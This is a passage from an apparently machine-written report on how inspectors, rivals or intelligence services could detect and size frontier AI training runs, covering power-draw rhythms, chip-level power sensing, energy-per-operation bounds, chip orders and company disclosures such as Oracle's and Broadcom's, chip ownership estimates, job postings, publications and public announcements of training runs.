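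The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which does not require specialized equipment. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second gave about as poor a result, because it mixes the high and low parts of the same cycle. The minimum of two readings a second assumes the meter has no filter to remove fast variations before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

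The high likelihood ratio holds only if a cluster that isn't training is running inference like that in the simulation. The tracker detects a repeating schedule, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues list as other possible causes computing jobs that run in a loop, inference requests sent at regular intervals, and models reading documents in large batches. A chip's power controller can also produce a rhythm. If such loads set off the alarm in 10 percent of windows instead of 1 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall to 9.6, and the same detection would raise the probability of training to only 71 percent.

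Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, a site that never trains would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. In simulation, combining a full day of windows could keep false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand. But a real site might run the same misleading job every day, and more readings would then not correct the error.

The larger uncertainty is whether real buildings behave like the simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real multi-chip site, and they did not model smoothing strong enough to flatten the load. They also looked only for training that keeps the chips in step. The rhythm might come and go during the later stage of a run, when the model spends much of its time generating answers.

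### Measurements at the chip

Kimpson and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones that work closer to the chip. Both earlier methods have the advantage of real measurements, and the accuracy figures that Kimpson and colleagues cite for them match the original papers.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that depends on memory speed.

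The other study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), needed no probe because it used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, its program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. These readings pass through software that the data center's operator controls, so an inspector would need hardware that prevents the operator from changing them.

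Neither figure predicts how well a meter outside the building would work. A chip running alone doesn't exchange results with other chips, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed one chip's power draw by only about 0.4 percent. The methods that work at the chip rely on finer details, which may be lost in the combined load of a building.

They may not transfer well between chips either. In November, Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program to new recordings from an H200 (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). One version mislabeled every recording of a model reading prompts as training, while the other mislabeled only 2.4 percent. Kimpson's own method first records the work that an operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within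 about three seconds. But when Kimpson made the reference recording on a single day, the method wrongly flagged 29 percent of ordinary answer-writing on other days. An inspector could arrange reference recordings over several days, which a spy usually could not do.

Operators can sometimes evade each of these methods, but doing so usually makes training much less efficient. In the building-level simulation, the most successful attempt hid about one run in seven for a full day and needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

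### Why energy doesn't give the number of operations

Once observers know that a site is training, they will want to know how large the run is. Adding up the energy it uses seems an obvious way to find out, because every operation costs some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this works badly. The basic relation is:

energy used = (number of operations × average energy per operation) + overhead

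The meter gives only the total on the left. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, so one joule could power anywhere from about 50 billion to more than a trillion operations. Most of the difference comes from the number format, because calculations with longer numbers switch more transistors. The values also matter, since multiplying zeros takes roughly half as much energy as multiplying the most demanding numbers. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. The overhead is also uncertain, because an idle chip drew anywhere from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

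The researchers then asked how much extra work an operator could hide from an inspector who has a perfect meter and knows how much work the operator has declared. They measured hidden work against the chip's declared capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the period at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in simpler number formats.

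This worst case combines several assumptions that favor the operator, and perhaps no real schedule satisfies them all at once. In an experiment on a real chip, the researchers hid 0.41 times the declared capacity. The true limit for that chip probably lies between this result and the worst-case figure.

Inspectors can do much better with more information. If they can repeat the declared work on their own hardware, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if they can also assume that the chip is already warm and that the hidden work resembles the two language-model computations the researchers measured. Both lower limits require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and the researchers say no method of observing it is ready for use. All the measurements come from one type of chip, and the researchers did not work out a limit for a whole data center.

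A rival lab has no declaration to check, but the lab it is watching probably doesn't choose its number format to make power readings misleading. The rival could assume a common format and estimate the run's size from its power use, though uncertainty about energy per operation alone could put the estimate off by perhaps a factor of two. It would also have to separate the run's power use from everything else at the site. A leaked power record would therefore reveal the dates of a run more reliably than its size.

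### What a foreign observer could measure

Inspectors could install a meter and protect it from tampering, but a foreign intelligence service would have to obtain meter readings secretly or take measurements from outside the fence. The table separates what researchers have shown from what such a service would still have to achieve.

| Source of readings | What researchers have shown | What remains conjecture |
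|---|---|---|
| Probe or counters at a chip | Recognition of training on real hardware | Getting the readings out of a guarded building unnoticed |
| Site's power meter | Recognition of training in simulation | Secret access to readings that are fast enough |
| Measurements on the grid | A link between AI sites and oscillations near one cycle a second | Tracing the rhythm to one site and one run from far away |
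| Radio or magnetic emissions | Recovery of details of a model from a chip's emissions | Doing the same through walls, among thousands of chips |
| Sound | A proposal to put microphones beside racks | Learning anything about a run from outside |

Access to the chips would reveal the most, but it would take an insider, an intruder or tampered equipment. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes a laboratory attack that used a small current sensor at a computer's ordinary ports to identify which family of neural network its graphics chip was running. This attack requires someone to plug in the sensor. An intruder who can already read the chips' own counters over the network may also be able to read the list of jobs, which would make the power analysis unnecessary.

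An outsider can take measurements from the grid without access to the building. Ko and Zhu cite reports from grid monitoring that linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second, which suggests that the rhythm can travel beyond the site. Grid operators know where large customers connect and have instruments across the network, but someone recording the grid's frequency from an ordinary wall outlet would have to separate one data center from every other source of disturbance, including other labs' training runs. Smaller sites would be even harder to identify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center of around 10 megawatts has a steady load like that of many other industrial customers, and no power signature that an outsider could recognize.

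Research on radio and magnetic emissions mostly concerns what a chip is computing rather than when a run starts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies that recovered the structure or parameters of neural networks from physical signals, some of them measured from a distance. An antenna hidden near a chip is therefore a serious threat to the secrecy of a lab's methods. A receiver outside a data center would be much less effective, because the signals of thousands of chips overlap and the walls weaken them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that even an inspector's antenna beside the rack only "might" pick up a chip's clock speed. The attack works in principle, but its range against a full data center is uncertain, which may help explain why participants in the RAND workshop disagreed about whether shielding is worth its cost.

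Sound is a more speculative signal. Transformers hum and fans change speed, so a microphone at the fence might detect that a site had become busier. But fans respond to temperature, which changes too slowly to track a rhythm that repeats every second, and a busy site may be serving more customers rather than training a model.

Someone tapping the site's internet connection would also miss the training rhythm. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the chips exchange their results over an internal network, and little of a run's traffic leaves the building. A run split between two distant campuses may be an exception, since some of the exchange has to travel between them. Encryption would hide the contents of that traffic but not necessarily its timing, and timing gave away the drone missions over Vietnam. The idea that anyone could recognize a training run from that timing is also conjecture.

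A service could still break into the site's own meters, or the utility's, but it might find the readings too infrequent to show the rhythm. Meta's control software at the 150-megawatt site records power once a second, and at that rate the simulated tracker missed two-thirds of the runs. Infrequent readings can still show when a large job starts and stops, because thousands of chips raise their power together at the start and drop it together at the end. In between, the load would stay high even at night. A rival that wanted only the dates of a run could learn a good deal from one reading every fifteen minutes.

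## Chip orders, cloud contracts and company accounts

A power meter can reveal a training run only once the chips are in place, but buyers often order the chips a year or more ahead. The buyer is usually not the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. One lab's decision to train larger models therefore leads to orders, loans and revenue at several other companies, many of which are publicly traded and must report regularly to investors.

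### How an order travels

When a lab signs a long contract to rent computing power, the cloud company adds the contract's value to its contracted future revenue, borrows money and orders servers. The server builder needs chips from a designer such as Nvidia or Broadcom. Designers have no factories for these chips, so they book production at a foundry, almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this type of memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

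| Company | What the order becomes | What outsiders may learn | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Contracted future revenue | Total value, rough years of payment | Customer's name, price |
| Lender | A loan or a stake in a joint venture | Amount, sometimes the lab and the megawatts | Delivery schedule |
| Chip designer | Order backlog, later revenue | Size of a large order, approximate delivery date | Customer's name |
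| Server builder | Sales and stocks of parts | Rising demand | Final user |
| Foundry or memory maker | Booked production | Demand for one kind of chip | The lab and often the cloud company |

Suppliers lower in the table give weaker signs because each mixes one lab's order with many others. In September 2025, for example, TrendForce relayed a report that Broadcom had raised its orders for advanced packaging. That was evidence of growing demand for Broadcom's chips, but not necessarily from any one lab, because Broadcom also designs chips for Google, Meta and ByteDance.

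Lenders may know more than shareholders, because they have to judge when a project will start earning money. Broadcom announced a venture with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for a gigawatt of computing for Anthropic, but the announcement did not explain Broadcom's role. Campbell and Pau reported in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom was providing a key financial guarantee for the $35 billion chip order.

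### What US companies have to disclose

If one customer provides 10 percent or more of a listed company's revenue, US accounting rules require the company to report that fact and the amount, but not the customer's name. The company must also report its remaining performance obligations, which S&P Global's *Oracle bets big on cloud growth as AI demand accelerates* (2025) defines as contracted sales that the company has yet to count as revenue. With the total, the company gives a rough schedule of when it expects to earn the money.

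A company that signs a major agreement outside its ordinary business has four business days to report it on Form 8-K, which covers material events between regular reports (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). Renting out servers is ordinary business for a cloud company, so even a huge contract may not trigger this rule. The company must still file a contract on which its business substantially depends. It may black out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps private, such as unit prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can ask to see the full text.

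A private lab has none of these duties until it prepares to list its shares, as Anthropic did in 2026. It must then publish a prospectus that describes its business, risks and large commitments, including the computing it has promised to pay for.

A confidentiality clause can keep a lab's name out of a supplier's report, but the lab's spending still counts toward the supplier's reported total. A lab may want to hide how much computing it has bought, but its supplier has a strong reason to disclose more than the law requires, because news of large contracts can raise its share price. Oracle's shares jumped when it announced its contracts in September 2025, and Broadcom's opened more than 10 percent higher on the day it announced a deal with OpenAI, according to Invezz's *Broadcom's mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025).

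### Oracle's unnamed customer

On June 11, 2025, Oracle (2025) reported remaining performance obligations of $138 billion. On June 30 it told the SEC that it had signed several large cloud contracts, one of which would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal year 2028. That fiscal year begins in June 2027, almost two years after the filing. Oracle disclosed the contracts in a fair-disclosure filing, which is meant to stop some investors from hearing important news before others. According to RCR Wireless' *Oracle signs $30 billion-a-year cloud contract, amid explosive growth*, it did so because its chief executive, Safra Catz, was about to tell her staff the same news.

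The filing did not name the customer, so journalists worked by elimination. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that few organizations could spend $30 billion a year on cloud services. Meta and Microsoft spent that much but built their own data centers, whereas OpenAI reportedly expected $125 billion in annual revenue by 2029. This was weak evidence against Meta, because companies that build data centers also rent them. Futuriom's *Oracle Shocks Wall Street* (2025) reported that in September Catz listed Meta, OpenAI and xAI among Oracle's large AI customers.

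The guess was still right or very nearly right. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Oracle then announced that its remaining performance obligations had reached $455 billion by the end of August, $317 billion more than three months earlier. Later in September, a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025), an investor in the Stargate project, valued OpenAI's July agreement with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, or about 95 percent of the increase.

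The details fit less well, because $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year, twice the figure in the June filing. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* quotes the schedule Oracle gave the SEC for the $455 billion: 10 percent in the first year, 25 percent over the next two, 34 percent over the two after that, and the rest later. The first five years total 69 percent, or about $314 billion. If all of OpenAI's $300 billion fell within those years, only about $14 billion would be left for Oracle's other customers, but the contracts Oracle already had in May were worth $138 billion.

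The five years probably start when the data centers open, so some of the money would arrive after August 2030. The June contract may also have been one of several with OpenAI, since Catz said Oracle had signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers that quarter. An observer who is confident about the customer could still get the delivery schedule badly wrong by dividing the total by five.

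The agreement covered up to 4.5 gigawatts, enough for about 3.2 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. By September 2026, Oracle had $664 billion in contracted revenue, $26 billion more than in June (Oracle, 2026). The total now includes so many large contracts that a rise of that size no longer identifies any one lab.

### Broadcom's $10 billion order

The other well-known guess of 2025 started from equally good information but named the wrong company. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a fourth customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks containing XPUs, Broadcom's custom chips. The press had already reported that OpenAI was designing a chip with Broadcom, and two newspapers confirmed it that week. IEEE Techblog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* (2025) presented the connection as fact in its headline. Tom's Hardware's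 *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* was more cautious, but noted that the delivery dates fitted reports of when OpenAI's chip would be ready.

On October 13, OpenAI and Broadcom confirmed that they were working together and announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. The same day, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said he would love a $10 billion purchase order from OpenAI's president but had not received one. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* says it had assumed, like everyone else, that OpenAI had placed such an order. It also argues that Kawwas did not strictly answer the question, though most people took his remark as a denial.

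In December, Tan identified the customer as Anthropic. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, the order was for racks of Ironwood, Google's latest TPU chip, and Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026.

People wrongly assumed that a new customer for custom chips must be designing its own, which fitted OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Anthropic was in fact buying a chip that Broadcom had already developed for Google, a possibility that few seem to have considered. The delivery dates did little to identify the customer, since almost any frontier lab would have wanted more chips in 2026. The many articles naming OpenAI largely repeated one guess, and anyone who believed them would have been wrong about both the chip and the lab.

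Bayes' rule shows how much Kawwas's remark should have changed that belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer had given OpenAI a 60 percent chance of being the customer, Anthropic 15 percent and all others 25 percent. Suppose also that the chance of Kawwas answering as he did was 5 percent if the customer was OpenAI and 50 percent otherwise. After the remark, the probabilities are 13 percent for OpenAI, 33 percent for Anthropic and 54 percent for the others. The denial makes OpenAI unlikely but doesn't identify the customer, and an observer who had left Anthropic off the list would now wrongly divide its share among other companies.

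Even the size of the order was hard to interpret. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the price in Broadcom's venture with Apollo and Blackstone, $10 billion buys about 290 megawatts of computing. The Next Platform estimated that OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of Broadcom equipment would cost $160 billion to $200 billion. At that price, $10 billion buys 500 to 625 megawatts.

Broadcom now names Anthropic publicly. In April 2026 it disclosed in an 8-K filing that Anthropic would expand to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU computing, Boardroom Alpha reports. The filing made the expansion dependent on "Anthropic's continued commercial success," according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, so the figure could still shrink. Tan has also mentioned a fifth customer with a $1 billion order, and in December 2025 he declined to say whether it was OpenAI.

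### Who owns the world's AI chips

Analysts can also start from the total number of chips sold and trace them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that owned them.

Most of the chips are Nvidia's. To divide them among buyers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that large cloud providers account for about half of its data center revenue. It splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. With the same share in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent.

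Such adjustments are sensible, but the evidence behind them can conflict. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024. Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed whether it did.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A million H100s in one place would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than New Carlisle's computing equipment can draw. Most of the untraced chips are probably spread among many small owners.

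At the end of 2025, the latest date in the data, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

### From owner to user, and from user to training run

An observer cannot tell from the owner's name which lab uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five labs.

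| Lab | Computing used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because it used mostly its own chips at a few well-studied sites. Google DeepMind's upper figure is two and a half times its lower one because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and products such as search. Being part of a large company therefore gives a lab some concealment, even if it takes no steps to hide its activity.

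Deal announcements also overlap. By The Next Platform's count, OpenAI had agreed by October 2025 to deploy 26 gigawatts of equipment from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* points out that Oracle has to buy chips to serve OpenAI, so adding the 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle would probably count some chips twice.

Orders also don't show how a lab will divide its computing between training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, less than half of the research and development computing went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other research. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing that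 year.

The type of chip sometimes suggests whether an order is for training. IEEE Techblog described OpenAI's Broadcom chip as one for running finished models, so a large order of that chip would be poor evidence of a coming training run. But labs use Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips for both training and running models.

Dates are more useful, within limits. Anthropic placed its $11 billion order about a year before delivery, and Oracle's filing came nearly two years before the revenue. That much notice gives an investor or a rival time to plan. But chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, and installation can take weeks or months more. Orders can suggest the half-year in which a lab will gain capacity, but the lab could start a run at any time after that.

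### What the cloud provider sees

A cloud provider could probably recognize a large training run more easily than any outside observer. It knows which machines a customer has reserved and from what date, and it has to know when they break. It can normally also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes much the same measurements for inspectors, who would attach network taps and power sensors to groups of chips. A provider that runs the building could install both. Security features in the chips can encrypt a customer's data and code while the chips work on them, and some versions are already common. These features protect the lab's methods better than its schedule, because the provider still has to deliver the machines on time and keep them running.

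Employees of chip suppliers and data center operators can also reveal a training run. A sales manager may know when a customer wants its next ten thousand chips, and a technician may hear that a certain data center hall must not be disturbed until the end of May. The lab does not choose these workers and may not know their names. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple tools for inspectors, partly because large-scale AI needs so many workers, but this also gives spies many people to approach.

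The risk is greater when the provider is also a competitor, as Google and SpaceX are for Anthropic. A contract can forbid the provider's cloud staff from telling its researchers anything about a customer's training run, but the customer would have trouble checking whether the staff comply.

Subletting limits what each company knows about a training run. Microsoft rents some computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The smaller company might see a run's power draw without knowing whose run it is, while Microsoft knows the customer but may not receive the detailed power readings. An observer would need information from both companies to link the run to the customer.

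### The same records in export control

The US government uses sales and shipping records to control which foreign companies can obtain advanced chips. Exporters must keep records of their buyers and shipments, and officials can compare the declared user with where the chips end up. Those records can reveal the scale and timing of a foreign lab's purchases, as Oracle's accounts did for OpenAI.

Researchers can make a rougher estimate from public accounts. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Chinese companies own partly from Nvidia's revenue on the H20, H800 and A800, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits, and it includes Huawei's chips in the Chinese total. That total, 1.1 million chips, is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips. Smuggled chips probably still appear in the worldwide total, which comes mostly from sales, but under the wrong owner.

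Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that only two included detecting illegal chip sales, and only two included using financial intelligence. They argue that governments could track new chips fairly reliably because few companies can make them, but that chips already sold are harder to find. Sales records alone would miss the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so enforcement has to cover cloud contracts too.

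## Hiring, publications and public statements

A lab that orders chips also needs people to install them, program them and build models with them. It has to advertise those jobs publicly to reach candidates it doesn't already know. Labs also publish research, talk to investors and journalists, and sometimes expose documents by mistake.

Hiring, publications and public statements matter most as signs of a lab's methods, which leave little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s fit in a single server, which no satellite or meter outside the building would pick out.

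### Job advertisements

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, about 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings. Only 7 percent, or about 50, were in research. Sales and related work made up 28 percent, so a large share of the openings had no bearing on training.

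The labs' research job openings suggested to rivals where each lab was putting its effort, but didn't reveal its techniques. Anthropic wanted people to build training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and learns from, including very realistic ones that take a long time to finish. OpenAI was hiring for a team that trains models with self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data, which other labs tend to outsource or advertise less visibly.

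Several job advertisements together can reveal far more than one. OpenAI advertised 15 jobs related to a consumer device. One concerned camera software for a portable, battery-powered product, another mentioned a custom chip, and a third involved running AI models on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was designing something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Two jobs in Singapore suggested that the company was preparing to manufacture it.

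When a lab first advertises a job, the title alone can reveal which chips it plans to use. For example, Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists a TPU Kernel Engineer, someone who writes low-level code for Google's chips. Rivals learn nothing new from that title now, because Broadcom has named Anthropic as a buyer of TPUs.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that the number of job openings does not show how many people a team has. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and a single listing can lead to ten hires or none.

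Job openings also go out of date quickly. In March, Anthropic had no openings for chip designers, and Denain and Hutcheson wrote that it had no project to develop its own chips. They were probably right, since Reuters reported in April that the company was exploring the idea but had no dedicated team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team, and it was advertising for engineers who had "shipped silicon." An observer who inferred from the March openings that Anthropic would not start designing chips in the next year would have been wrong by August.

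### New sites and staff moves

Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles* reported at least 35 openings for technicians at OpenAI's Abilene site in early 2025, along with three site leads and an engineer to test the building's systems. Oracle began delivering racks of chips there in June, so the advertisements gave a few months' warning.

Hiring can also reveal that a lab is expanding into a new region before it names a site. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*, Anthropic advertised for specialists in data center contracts in London and Sydney. In *Data Center Transaction Principal, Europe*, the company warned applicants that they would not be joining an established leasing team. By June 15, 2026, it was also advertising in *Senior Data Center Capacity Delivery Manager, AUS* (2026) for someone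 in Sydney to make sure partners delivered leased data centers on time. A lab that needs a delivery manager has probably signed a deal or is close to one, but an observer would still have to search a large country for the site.

That August, Simpson Thacher's *Macquarie Asset Management and GIC to Form Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, that would build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. The law firm's description of the deal gives no location. Macquarie is Australian, but it invests all over the world, so its involvement doesn't show that the deal is connected with the job in Sydney.

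Some job advertisements state what a site is for. In *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead*, OpenAI told applicants that it designs its Stargate campuses for both frontier training and inference, but this doesn't show which of the two a site is doing at a given time. OpenAI's *Industrial Compute* names a model, GPT-5.6, but the name helps a rival only if the advertisement appears before the model becomes public.

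Job changes reveal the names of a lab's staff as well as its plans. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI hiring for Stargate data center sourcing manager, infrastructure strategy manager* identified four previously unreported recent hires, with their former employers and the months they joined. Many people post the same details on professional networking sites. A rival can use them to guess what a lab is about to build, and an intelligence service can also use them to find people to approach.

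Senior hires are easier to interpret. OpenAI confirmed in November 2025 that it had hired Intel's technology chief, Sachin Katti, to lead its infrastructure organization. In *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware*, James connects the hire with OpenAI's efforts to design more of its own hardware. Anthropic later hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip program. The Next Web treats that hire as a sign that Anthropic had moved from exploring chips to developing them.

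An observer would have a manageable number of people to follow. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, and suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to detect hiring by organizations they are watching.

### How well hiring predicts a company's plans

*Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues, 2019) found that when companies advertised more jobs, their later performance tended to improve. The link was stronger when the companies were probably hiring to grow rather than to replace people who had left. *Identifying Overvalued Stocks with Corporate Job Postings* reports that the rate of job advertising predicts sales growth for at least three years, even after accounting for spending on research and equipment.

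Both studies are about companies in general, and neither tests whether job advertisements reveal a particular project. The evidence for AI labs is thin, consisting of individual cases like those above, none of which shows when a training run took place. People also mostly write about the cases in which an advertisement revealed something.

There is better evidence that companies know rivals read their job advertisements. *Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2025), which uses data on American manufacturers from 2014 to 2017, found that private companies wrote shorter advertisements than listed companies for similar jobs. After a 2016 law gave trade secrets more protection, advertisements for innovative jobs became about three percentage points less detailed relative to those for other jobs. Sran suggests that companies left out details to benefit fully from the law. The change was smaller where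 suitable workers were hard to find.

Competition can also push companies to disclose more. Yi Cao and colleagues found that companies facing intense technological competition listed an average of 27 more specific skills in their job advertisements (George Mason University, *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital*, 2024). Cao's explanation is that they would rather leak some information than hire the wrong people. The effect was much weaker among companies with breakthrough inventions, perhaps because they had more to lose. Frontier labs compete fiercely for a few researchers but have a great deal to lose, so these findings don't clearly predict how much they will disclose.

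### Papers, patents and silence

A published paper gives rivals a method. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and competitors then used it to build their own models. Even without the details, a rival that learns a technique works at large scale can skip testing alternatives. A paper's author list also shows who works on the subject.

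Patent applications also reveal methods, but the United States normally doesn't publish them until 18 months after filing, by which time a lab may have trained several more models. A lab can avoid publication by keeping the method a trade secret, at the risk that someone else discovers it independently.

Companies have become less open about how they train models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources used to build a model.

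Some of the drop comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made others stricter. They also included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and scored six companies that had not submitted reports. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports the drop from 58 to 40, but this is the same measurement.

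According to Wan and colleagues, companies are probably secretive because copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data and because they may see their computing as an advantage over competitors. These pressures don't keep every company quiet. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, though it doesn't compete at the frontier and probably gives up less by being open.

AI labs are already so secretive that an observer can learn far less from further silence than Flerov did. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Under a rule like that, a gap of a few months in a team's publications means almost nothing. An observer would learn more by following individuals and looking for several specialists in one subject who join the same lab and all stop publishing. Scher notes that the International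 Atomic Energy Agency already reviews open scientific papers as part of its nuclear inspections, and that the practice could extend to AI.

A lab's results can also reveal a model that it hasn't released. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Rivals learned that the model existed and could do research mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the company removed three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A rival could calculate that the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them, which is a better measure of its ability than the number of manuscripts. The release date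 shows that a usable version existed before October 6, but not when its training began or ended.

### Announcements of training runs

Sometimes a company simply announces that it is training a model. Four examples allow at least a partial check.

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | OpenAI wrote that it had recently begun training its next frontier model | GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and GPT-5 after fourteen, and the statement could have meant either |
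| July 22, 2024 | Elon Musk posted that training had started in Memphis, on a cluster of 100,000 H100s | The site probably had power for about 76,000 at most, and Musk announced six weeks later that the full cluster had just come online |
| October 30, 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, with smaller versions due early in 2025 | Meta released two smaller versions in April 2025, while the largest was still in training |
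| July 2025 | OpenAI announced that it had begun early training and inference at Abilene | Abilene grew into one of the three largest AI sites, but the statement did not identify a model |

Built In's *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout* reported the Abilene statement. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but Abilene received its first racks only in June, so most of the model's training is unlikely to have happened there.

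All four statements were at least partly true. Musk's chip count was the least accurate, since it seems to have described the finished cluster rather than the one that was running. It was hard to predict a release date from any of the statements. Someone who read OpenAI's statement in May 2024 and guessed the wrong model would have been off by about five months on the release date. Four well-known statements are too few to show how often executives exaggerate, especially as outsiders can't check most claims about a run.

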